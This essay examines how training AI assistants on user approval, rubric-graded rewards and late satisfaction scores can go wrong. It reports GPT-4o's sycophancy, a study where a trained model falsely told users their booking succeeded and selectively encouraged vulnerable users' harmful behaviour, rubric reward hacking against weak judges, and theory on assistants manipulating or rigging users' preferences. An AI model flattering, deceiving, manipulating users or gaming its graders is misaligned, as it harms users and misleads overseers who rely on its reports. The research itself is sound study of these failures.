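The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

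OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift.

To see how this could happen, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts half as much as the main reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 1.1 to 1.05. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the rewards or a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem the ratings caused.

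The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured immediate approval. The test recorded thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, which reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled when the tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success.

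In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, from August 2025, says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but doesn't describe the new measures. It says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success, and that OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but people in the companion trial became more eager to return as their enjoyment fell.

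### When only two users in a hundred are vulnerable

GPT-4o's increased sycophancy was easy to notice because it affected users in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on reactions could produce harm that most users never encounter. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users. The four settings were emotional support, bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions, and in each one a model could get better ratings by behaving badly.

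In the booking setting, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in most of them.

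Williams and colleagues then made the emotional-support setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background information implied that they were easily persuaded or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

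A system that maximises approval has an incentive to treat people differently whenever it can predict who would approve of what. The same ability lets a travel assistant recommend the castle walk only to people who aren't already tired. Treating people differently also makes the harm hard to find. Even if the model treated every vulnerable user badly, 98% of conversations would look normal. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

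The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data and using AI judges to remove problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The experiments can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the users' weaknesses and put clues about them in the text. A real chatbot would have to infer vulnerability from what people tell it, though people tell chatbots a lot about themselves.

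### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, for three risks. A conversation could distort someone's beliefs, for example if the AI confirms a persecution theory. It could replace their values with the AI's, for example if the AI declares their partner "toxic". It could also lead them to act against their values, for example if the AI writes a break-up message that they send unchanged.

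The researchers used other versions of Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves. The classifier's labels were within one level of human raters' labels over 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

Thumbs ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in moderately or severely risky conversations with the share in all rated conversations. They plot these shares without giving the percentages in the text, but the directions of the differences are clear. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

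| What was at risk | Severe cases, in the sample of 1.5 million | Approval of risky conversations | Approval when the harm had apparently happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Values | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

People who sent a message written by Claude and then regretted it gave low ratings, as the shoppers in the RLHS study did after learning what they had bought. But the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly follow from how the cases were chosen. People who had adopted a false belief mostly didn't know it was false and kept giving favorable ratings. Waiting longer to collect ratings would help with regretted messages, but it would help with false beliefs only if something revealed the truth.

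These ratings come from people who chose to press a button, so they probably over-represent very good and very bad conversations, as Anthropic notes. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. A difference in topic doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because Sharma and colleagues found it in every subject area they examined.

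They also checked whether a reward model would pass the bias on. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited risky replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected the ones scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This didn't change the share of risky replies much. So this reward model didn't strongly reproduce the users' apparent preference for risky replies, but it didn't correct it either.

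### Approval and correction

Users' reactions are useful mainly because they are plentiful and realistic. If 4% of conversations contain feedback, a service with 100 million conversations a day gets four million comments, far more than any survey of returning travellers would collect. The comments are about people's real tasks, in circumstances that a paid evaluator wouldn't know about. They can also reveal errors that AI judges miss.

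Collecting more reactions doesn't correct for bias in which users react, for politeness, or for the fact that most people react before they know how things turned out. These problems affect approval more than correction. When the traveller says the museum is closed on Mondays, she is usually reporting something she already knows, so it matters little that she hasn't been to Lisbon yet. But a thumbs-up for the plan is her prediction of how the trip will go, based on the assistant's own description of it.

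Learning from corrections and ignoring praise also carries a risk, because a model can avoid corrections by making errors that nobody notices, as the booking assistant did when it hid its failures. SDPO is less exposed to this risk than a method that rewards the absence of complaints, because it changes an answer only in response to what the user says next. In the tests on real conversations, it also learned from replies to other models' answers, so its own answers couldn't influence those replies. A chatbot that trains on fresh replies to its own answers, as in the training with simulated users, lacks that protection. Over many rounds of such training, errors that no user noticed would never be corrected, and the model could come to favour such errors.

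A developer can check for this by comparing late scores from users of two versions, one trained on reactions and one trained without them. OpenAI's A/B test already had two groups of users who could be asked for late scores. The thumbs ratings couldn't replace these scores, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

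## Written criteria graded by an AI model

Users' reactions come too early and their late scores are too rare, so a developer may decide to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. Such a list is a *rubric*. For each request, a person or a language model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. Another model, the judge, reads the assistant's answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

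reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose the rubric for the Lisbon trip has three criteria:

- The hotel has a view and costs less than €100 a night (weight 3).
- Every day has at least two activities (weight 2).
- The plan gives the opening times of every museum (weight 1).

Suppose the plan the traveller booked, which has the cheap hotel with a view, also lists the opening times. It leaves two days empty, so it scores (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67. An assistant trained on this rubric would learn to fill those days and score 1. But the traveller thought the empty days were the best part of her trip, and the hotel would still be at the top of a steep street. The plan that scored 1 would therefore disappoint her more than the one she booked.

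An AI model can score a plan against a rubric within seconds, and a criterion such as "both hotels are the same type" can cover the whole plan, which fixed rewards for single bookings can't do. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how developers add rubrics to tasks where a program can already check the final answer, and use them to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no such check exists. But a rubric is still a foresight judgement, and its author usually makes it before seeing the plan.

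### Gains in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test. It trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 questions in medicine and a similar number in science. Larger models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question based on a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against them.

In the main baseline, the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing any criteria. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It was only slightly better than a stronger baseline, in which the judge compared each answer with the reference answer.

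In the best method, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single overall score instead of using the weighted formula. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune. Using one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "the response is concise", did worse because it didn't cover what each question required.

The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but in one way more convincing. HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge there too, so some of the 31% may come from learning which answers that judge scores highly.

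A further experiment on HealthBench suggests that much of the benefit depends on the reference answers. Models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, about the same as those trained with rubrics written by doctors (34.8%). When the rubric writer had no reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%, hardly better than the 31.7% from comparing answers with the reference directly. The Lisbon trip has no reference answer, because nobody knows what the ideal week for this traveller and her father would be.

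### Wrong marks and missing criteria

Suppose the rubric also requires a visit to the house where the father's parents lived. The judge sees an address in the plan and marks the criterion as met, but the address is in the wrong street. A judge with access to old records could avoid this grading error. The problem with the steep street comes from an omission in the rubric. No criterion mentions walking, so even a perfect judge would not deduct marks for it.

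Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model on medical questions and on science questions, in each field once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). To find grading errors, they had a panel of three leading models mark the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

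With the weak judge, the share of apparent new progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. On HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% and then slipped to 27.7%, while the scores the weak judge gave it kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 31.6%.

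The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. They gave full credit for partly met criteria, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of how much the choice of judge would matter in training. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on answers not tailored to either judge, the weak one scored 76 and the stronger one 80 on a standard measure of agreement. Training magnified the difference because a model that learns by trial and error finds answers its judge wrongly rewards and produces more of them.

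Better grading did nothing about omissions. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4% of questions. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
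| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics tend to list. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding something, such as a false claim. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is harder than listing what it should mention. The trained model's answers became almost three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics.

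The size of the decline is also uncertain. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors, which probably lowered the trained model's ratings. On HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by only 0.24. No person rated the answers' overall quality in either comparison.

A trip planner would face the same pressure. People who write a rubric for a holiday will think of sights, restaurants and tickets, but few would think to reward leaving two days empty.

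### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A rubric can also contain criteria that are wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such criteria in *ImpossibleRubrics*, using 169 questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid outcomes, but the evidence includes no trials of prevention. The honest answer is that nobody can derive a figure from it. A model that wrote a rubric for this question treated the lack of trials as zero probability, and included a criterion that gave its full marks for "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest one scored 36.

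The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. A verifying model checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, a list of the claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit.

The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and still scores at least as well as the honest one. On 150 of the questions, rubrics from eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time. On 45 hard questions, chosen because at least two of three models had already failed on them, the failure rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the certificates never failed on those 45, but anyone writing from a certificate already knows that the question has no answer.

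Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard questions, three models' failure rates fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%. Only the fall from 67% to 49% was statistically significant, and that was without correcting for testing three models.

These percentages depend heavily on the verifying model. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the verifier, and the failure rate was 33%, 76% or 67%. The attacker also reads the rubric, whereas a model in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The experiment shows that generated rubrics can reward false answers, but only roughly how often.

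Whether travel advice was good is often known only after the trip. If a traveller asks whether her father will enjoy Lisbon, the conversation doesn't contain enough evidence to tell, and the best reply may be a question about his health. Training the assistant with a rubric that gives points for a clear recommendation would teach it not to ask.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed rubric gives a model a fixed target. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy "well organised" on every question, whatever the rest of the answer contains. They try to remedy this by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the summary earns points only some of the time. The grader uses the same reduced rubric for all answers to a question, which keeps their scores comparable.

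Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with a cheap judge and checked them with a stronger one, on questions from outside the training data. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's scores were:

| Field | Best score, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Late average, half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

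Dropout raised scores by up to 7 points late in training, but they still fell far below their peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the score to 27.7%, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered.

Removing criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a whole, which added another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

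Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per setting, and a repeated run gives reason for caution. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, from 23.2% to 26.2%, for a model with 4 billion parameters trained with dropout, but a second dropout run scored 23.1%. The 2.8-point gain from grouping was measured against that weaker run, and grouping would have looked slightly harmful against the better one.

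The table suggests that stopping at the right moment would work better than dropout, since the peak scores with the full rubric are higher than the late averages with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's scores keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require another judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability that the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rose while training was working. With the weak judge, it levelled off or fell at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

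Neither remedy can add a missing criterion. If a rubric doesn't mention walking, the father's knee never affects the reward, no matter how a developer samples from the rubric.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

All of these methods rely on an AI judge, whose reliability is hardest to establish when quality is hard to specify. Research proposals are a good test because, as with travel plans, nobody knows how well one will work until someone carries it out.

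In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at a low effort setting to 60% at the maximum.

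Most models did better with the researchers' scoring guide than without it, but some still applied it wrongly. The guide said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Models focused on this anyway, and removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's estimated probabilities by up to 25 points.

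The experts' 77% should be read alongside their rate of agreement with each other, which was only 53% before discussion and without selecting for confidence. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% to different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A rubric has to fix those weights before anyone sees the results. The experts had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

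The test measures agreement with experts' predictions, since nobody carried out the proposals and compared the results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to doing so. Six models proposed and ranked small experiments, a separate system tried to run all 415, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down.

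Unreliable AI graders matter more as models get better at satisfying them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits what Mahmoud and colleagues measured in much smaller models.

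### What a traveller can say beforehand

Some of what satisfies the Lisbon traveller could go into a rubric before she leaves:

| What matters to her | When anyone could know it | What a rubric could do |
|---|---|---|
| Her budget and dates | Before the trip, from her request | State them as criteria |
| Her father's knee | Before the trip, if somebody asks | Reward asking about walking |
| Seeing the right house | Before the trip, with the right records | State the aim, if the judge can check the address |
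| Whether the view is worth the climb | After a few days on the hill | Guess a weight |
| The pleasure of two empty days | During or after the trip | Nothing, unless earlier travellers reported it |
| An airport strike | When it happens | Reward a backup plan |

Rubrics seem most dependable for checking requirements and verifiable facts, and least dependable for judging how much each thing matters and how the parts of a trip combine. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar split in research. When experts compared AI-written proposals with human papers blind, the AI proposals were closest in presentation, which is visible on the page, and furthest behind in expected success, which depends on what happens when somebody does the work.

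The developer can use late satisfaction scores to revise the rubric. If several travellers complain about steep streets, the developer can add a criterion that the assistant ask about walking. The developer can also estimate the weights from past trips instead of guessing them, using the same regression that divided a score among activities. If trips with every day full average 6.5 and otherwise similar trips with an empty day average 7.3, the criterion that every day should have two activities should get a negative weight. The resulting rubric is a kind of surrogate index, so the developer would need new late scores to check that it still predicts satisfaction after the assistant has trained on it.

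When a traveller can state her own criteria, the assistant may not need to be trained on them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, the panel scored the untrained model at 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 when the model could read it, while training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. Medical rubrics contain many of the facts that a good answer needs, so the gain for a travel plan would probably be smaller. The traveller can put her budget and her father's knee directly into her request, but she couldn't have asked for two empty days, because she didn't know she would like them until she was in Lisbon.

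## When the system changes what satisfies people

Late judgements are useful partly because they reflect what people discover they like, as when the Lisbon traveller found that she liked empty days. But a traveller's tastes may change between asking for help and scoring the trip, and the assistant may have caused some of the change. A high score could then mean that the assistant served her tastes well, or that it gave her new ones that were easier to serve.

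Suppose a traveller values a museum trip at 6 and a beach trip at 3. Her assistant can book either trip now, or it can first spend a few weeks persuading her to prefer the beach, after which she values the museum at 2 and the beach at 9.

| Plan | Score by her first tastes | Score by her final tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Museum, no persuasion | 6 | 6 |
| Beach, no persuasion | 3 | 3 |
| Persuasion, then museum | 6 | 2 |
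| Persuasion, then beach | 3 | 9 |

A developer who trains on late scores will reinforce the persuasion, because 9 is higher than 6. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because this traveller, unlike the shoppers who bought the wrong television, has no false belief for hindsight to correct. She has been to the beach, nobody lied to her, and her 9 is sincere.

### Rewards that depend on a changing person

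Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. The standard model of states, actions and rewards, a *Markov decision process*, has one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change the person as well as the world, so the model needs the probability

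T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action *a*, taken in state *s* with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to state *s′* and cognitive state θ′.

Carroll and colleagues call such a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The traveller's case is ambiguous because her first tastes favour the museum and her later ones favour the beach. Adding information to the state solved the problem of the matching hotels, but it doesn't solve this one, because even if an assistant tracks her tastes and calculates both scores, somebody still has to decide which one counts.

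### Eight answers to whose tastes count

To see how the possible answers differ, suppose the persuasion itself annoys her. It costs 4 points by her first tastes and nothing by her later ones. Suppose also that without the assistant she would keep her first tastes and book the museum herself. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which would have these effects:

| Objective | Tastes used to score each step | Result in the example | Main weakness |
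|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Persuasion, then beach | Rewards any influence that makes her easier to please |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that moment | Museum for one trip, persuasion for two or more | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Museum | Can lock in old tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Museum | Gives up on helping her tastes improve |
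| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that moment, which the assistant may not alter | Museum | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Those she has at that moment, looking one step ahead | Museum | Can still reward quick influence, and plans badly |
| Privileged | Those that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the choice | Requires a judgement about which tastes are right |
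| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | All those she could come to have | Museum | May permit only doing nothing |

The final-reward objective uses a person's late judgement as the reward. It leaves out everything the person wanted earlier, so Carroll and colleagues think it gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. They say ordinary RLHF for chatbots is similar, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

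Real-time reward can still favor changing a person's tastes, even though it counts each experience as the person feels it at the time. For a single trip, persuasion followed by the beach scores −4 + 9 = 5, which is less than the museum's 6. Over two trips, it scores −4 + 18 = 14, compared with 12 for the museum. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple setting with two sets of tastes and no way to return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Even if the persuasion scored −100, the total with persuasion would be higher by the thirty-fourth trip.

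A shorter planning horizon removes the incentive to change what satisfies people but can create other bad incentives. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because only a longer horizon takes that distrust into account.

Under initial reward, a system gains no advantage by persuading people, but it can hold them to views they would otherwise outgrow. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories and will pull him back if he loses interest. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

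An assistant that optimizes initial reward can also change people as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, but then he hates the life. By his original standard, the assistant should keep encouraging him, however miserable he is.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. The assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to *every* set of tastes the person could come to have. It then picks a plan that no other permitted plan improves on. The assistant could find the traveller a cheaper ticket for the same museum, but it could not persuade her to go to the beach, because her initial tastes rate the beach below the trip she would have booked herself. In Bob's case, it could only do nothing.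 A therapist or teacher held to this rule could do very little for anyone whose current outlook rejects the help.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately keep their examples simple and assume that the designer knows every possible set of tastes and how each action changes them. Even this knowledge doesn't settle which influence is acceptable, because the same scores can describe very different situations. Suppose the "persuasion" in the example were a course of swimming lessons for someone afraid of water, who found them unpleasant at first and now loves the beach. The scores would be the same, but most people would call the lessons help.

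### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether a short conversation changes whom people want to talk to next. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for five minutes of text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the final sample was 944 people.

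The AI got clearly better ratings than human partners only from people who had asked for an AI. An automated judge found no difference in how much empathy the AI showed to people who had chosen it and people who hadn't, so the difference in ratings seems to come from how people received the replies. But talking to the AI raised people's opinion of its emotional support by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, whichever partner they had wanted.

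Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are *path-dependent*, meaning that past experience with one kind of partner makes people more likely to choose it again.

Most of this gap came from the people who talked to a human. According to the paper's counts, 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. In the human group, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. The before and after questions were worded slightly differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that five minutes with a sympathetic stranger changed people's preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot.

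### A month of daily conversations

The longer study, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, gives better evidence that using AI can draw people towards it. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

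Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the topic:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

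The groups started at different levels, but the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for people's initial preference. Compared with the non-personal group, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group and about twice as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

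Everyone used ChatGPT, so the random assignment can show the effect of what people talked about but not the effect of using AI at all. The non-personal group makes it unlikely that the shift came from the passing of time or from answering the survey twice. The study started with 2,539 people, but the analysis left out those who missed too many tasks or used the chatbot too little, so the results describe people who kept doing the tasks and using the chatbot. Shi and colleagues measured what participants said they would choose, but didn't record whom they actually turned to or whether the shift was good for them.

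People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. This correlation doesn't show that validation caused the choice, because someone who confides more gives the chatbot more feelings to validate.

Nobody trained GPT-4o to shift these preferences during the month. But a developer who rewarded a model when people chose it as their conversation partner at the end would be rewarding it for making conversations personal. That might look like a poor result judged by the preferences people reported on the first day, when 82.6% of the personal group would have chosen a human for such talks.

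### Asking the parent who gives the easier answer

An assistant can also steer what it learns about its user's wishes, as the trip planner did with its leading questions. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* sets out two conditions that would prevent this, using the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The child adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while success as a doctor is hard and earns a reward of 1.

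A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal the answer but cannot alter it. Which condition holds depends on what the parents would say:

| The parents' answers | What the child's choice of parent does | Type of process |
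|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Changes nothing on average, but decides the career when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents always agree, though the child doesn't know on what | Only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |

In a riggable process, the agent may even accept a loss that serves none of its possible goals. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child pursues. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point from asking the father and becoming a doctor.

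An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it gets 1 when its opponent wins instead. The two rewards remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

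The researchers also tested a simulated agent on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two careers, so going straight for the money earned 4.9, which is half of 10, minus a small penalty for moving. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while an agent that accepted the answer earned 0.9. A trip planner has the same reason not to ask about a bad knee if it expects an inconvenient answer.

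The proposed remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering. For the traveller, this means scoring trips by the tastes she would have had without the assistant, as the natural-shifts objective does. The drawback is that people must settle in advance how the learning works. If they can modify the process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, and regular late feedback is a way of modifying it.

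Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss another way to remove the incentive. A system that follows whatever instructions a user gives, but adds up its rewards across instructions, gains by talking the user into easier requests. They suggest having the system rank outcomes under each set of instructions without comparing outcomes across sets. If the same approach were applied to tastes, an assistant could say which trip is best for someone who likes museums and which is best for someone who likes beaches, but it would have no reason to change anyone's taste from one to the other. Nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

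### The fox and the grapes

People also adjust their wishes without anyone persuading them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Someone who comes to want only what seems available has formed an *adaptive preference*. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster raises two objections to the utilitarian idea that we should satisfy people's desires, whatever produced them. First, if people could adapt to anything, anything we did would satisfy them, and we couldn't use the theory to decide what to do. Second, it seems wrong to settle for satisfying the fox's adapted desire, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

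Both objections apply to late scores. An assistant that could make a traveller enjoy any trip would get top scores for every trip, so her scores would no longer help anyone choose between them. The fox's problem can arise even with an assistant that never tries to influence anyone. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's father says he has never cared for castles, when he actually stopped caring because his knee can't manage the stairs. If the planner leaves out the castle because of what he said, it gets an 8, but looking for a step-free route might have revealed that he loves castles.

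The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives more serious examples. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, she describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other women report abuse to the police. Her later judgement seems a much better guide than her earlier one, so a rule that always favoured initial preferences would go wrong here. In a 2001 article with the same title, Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She proposes instead a list of central human capabilities, including many that people have often preferred to deny to women.

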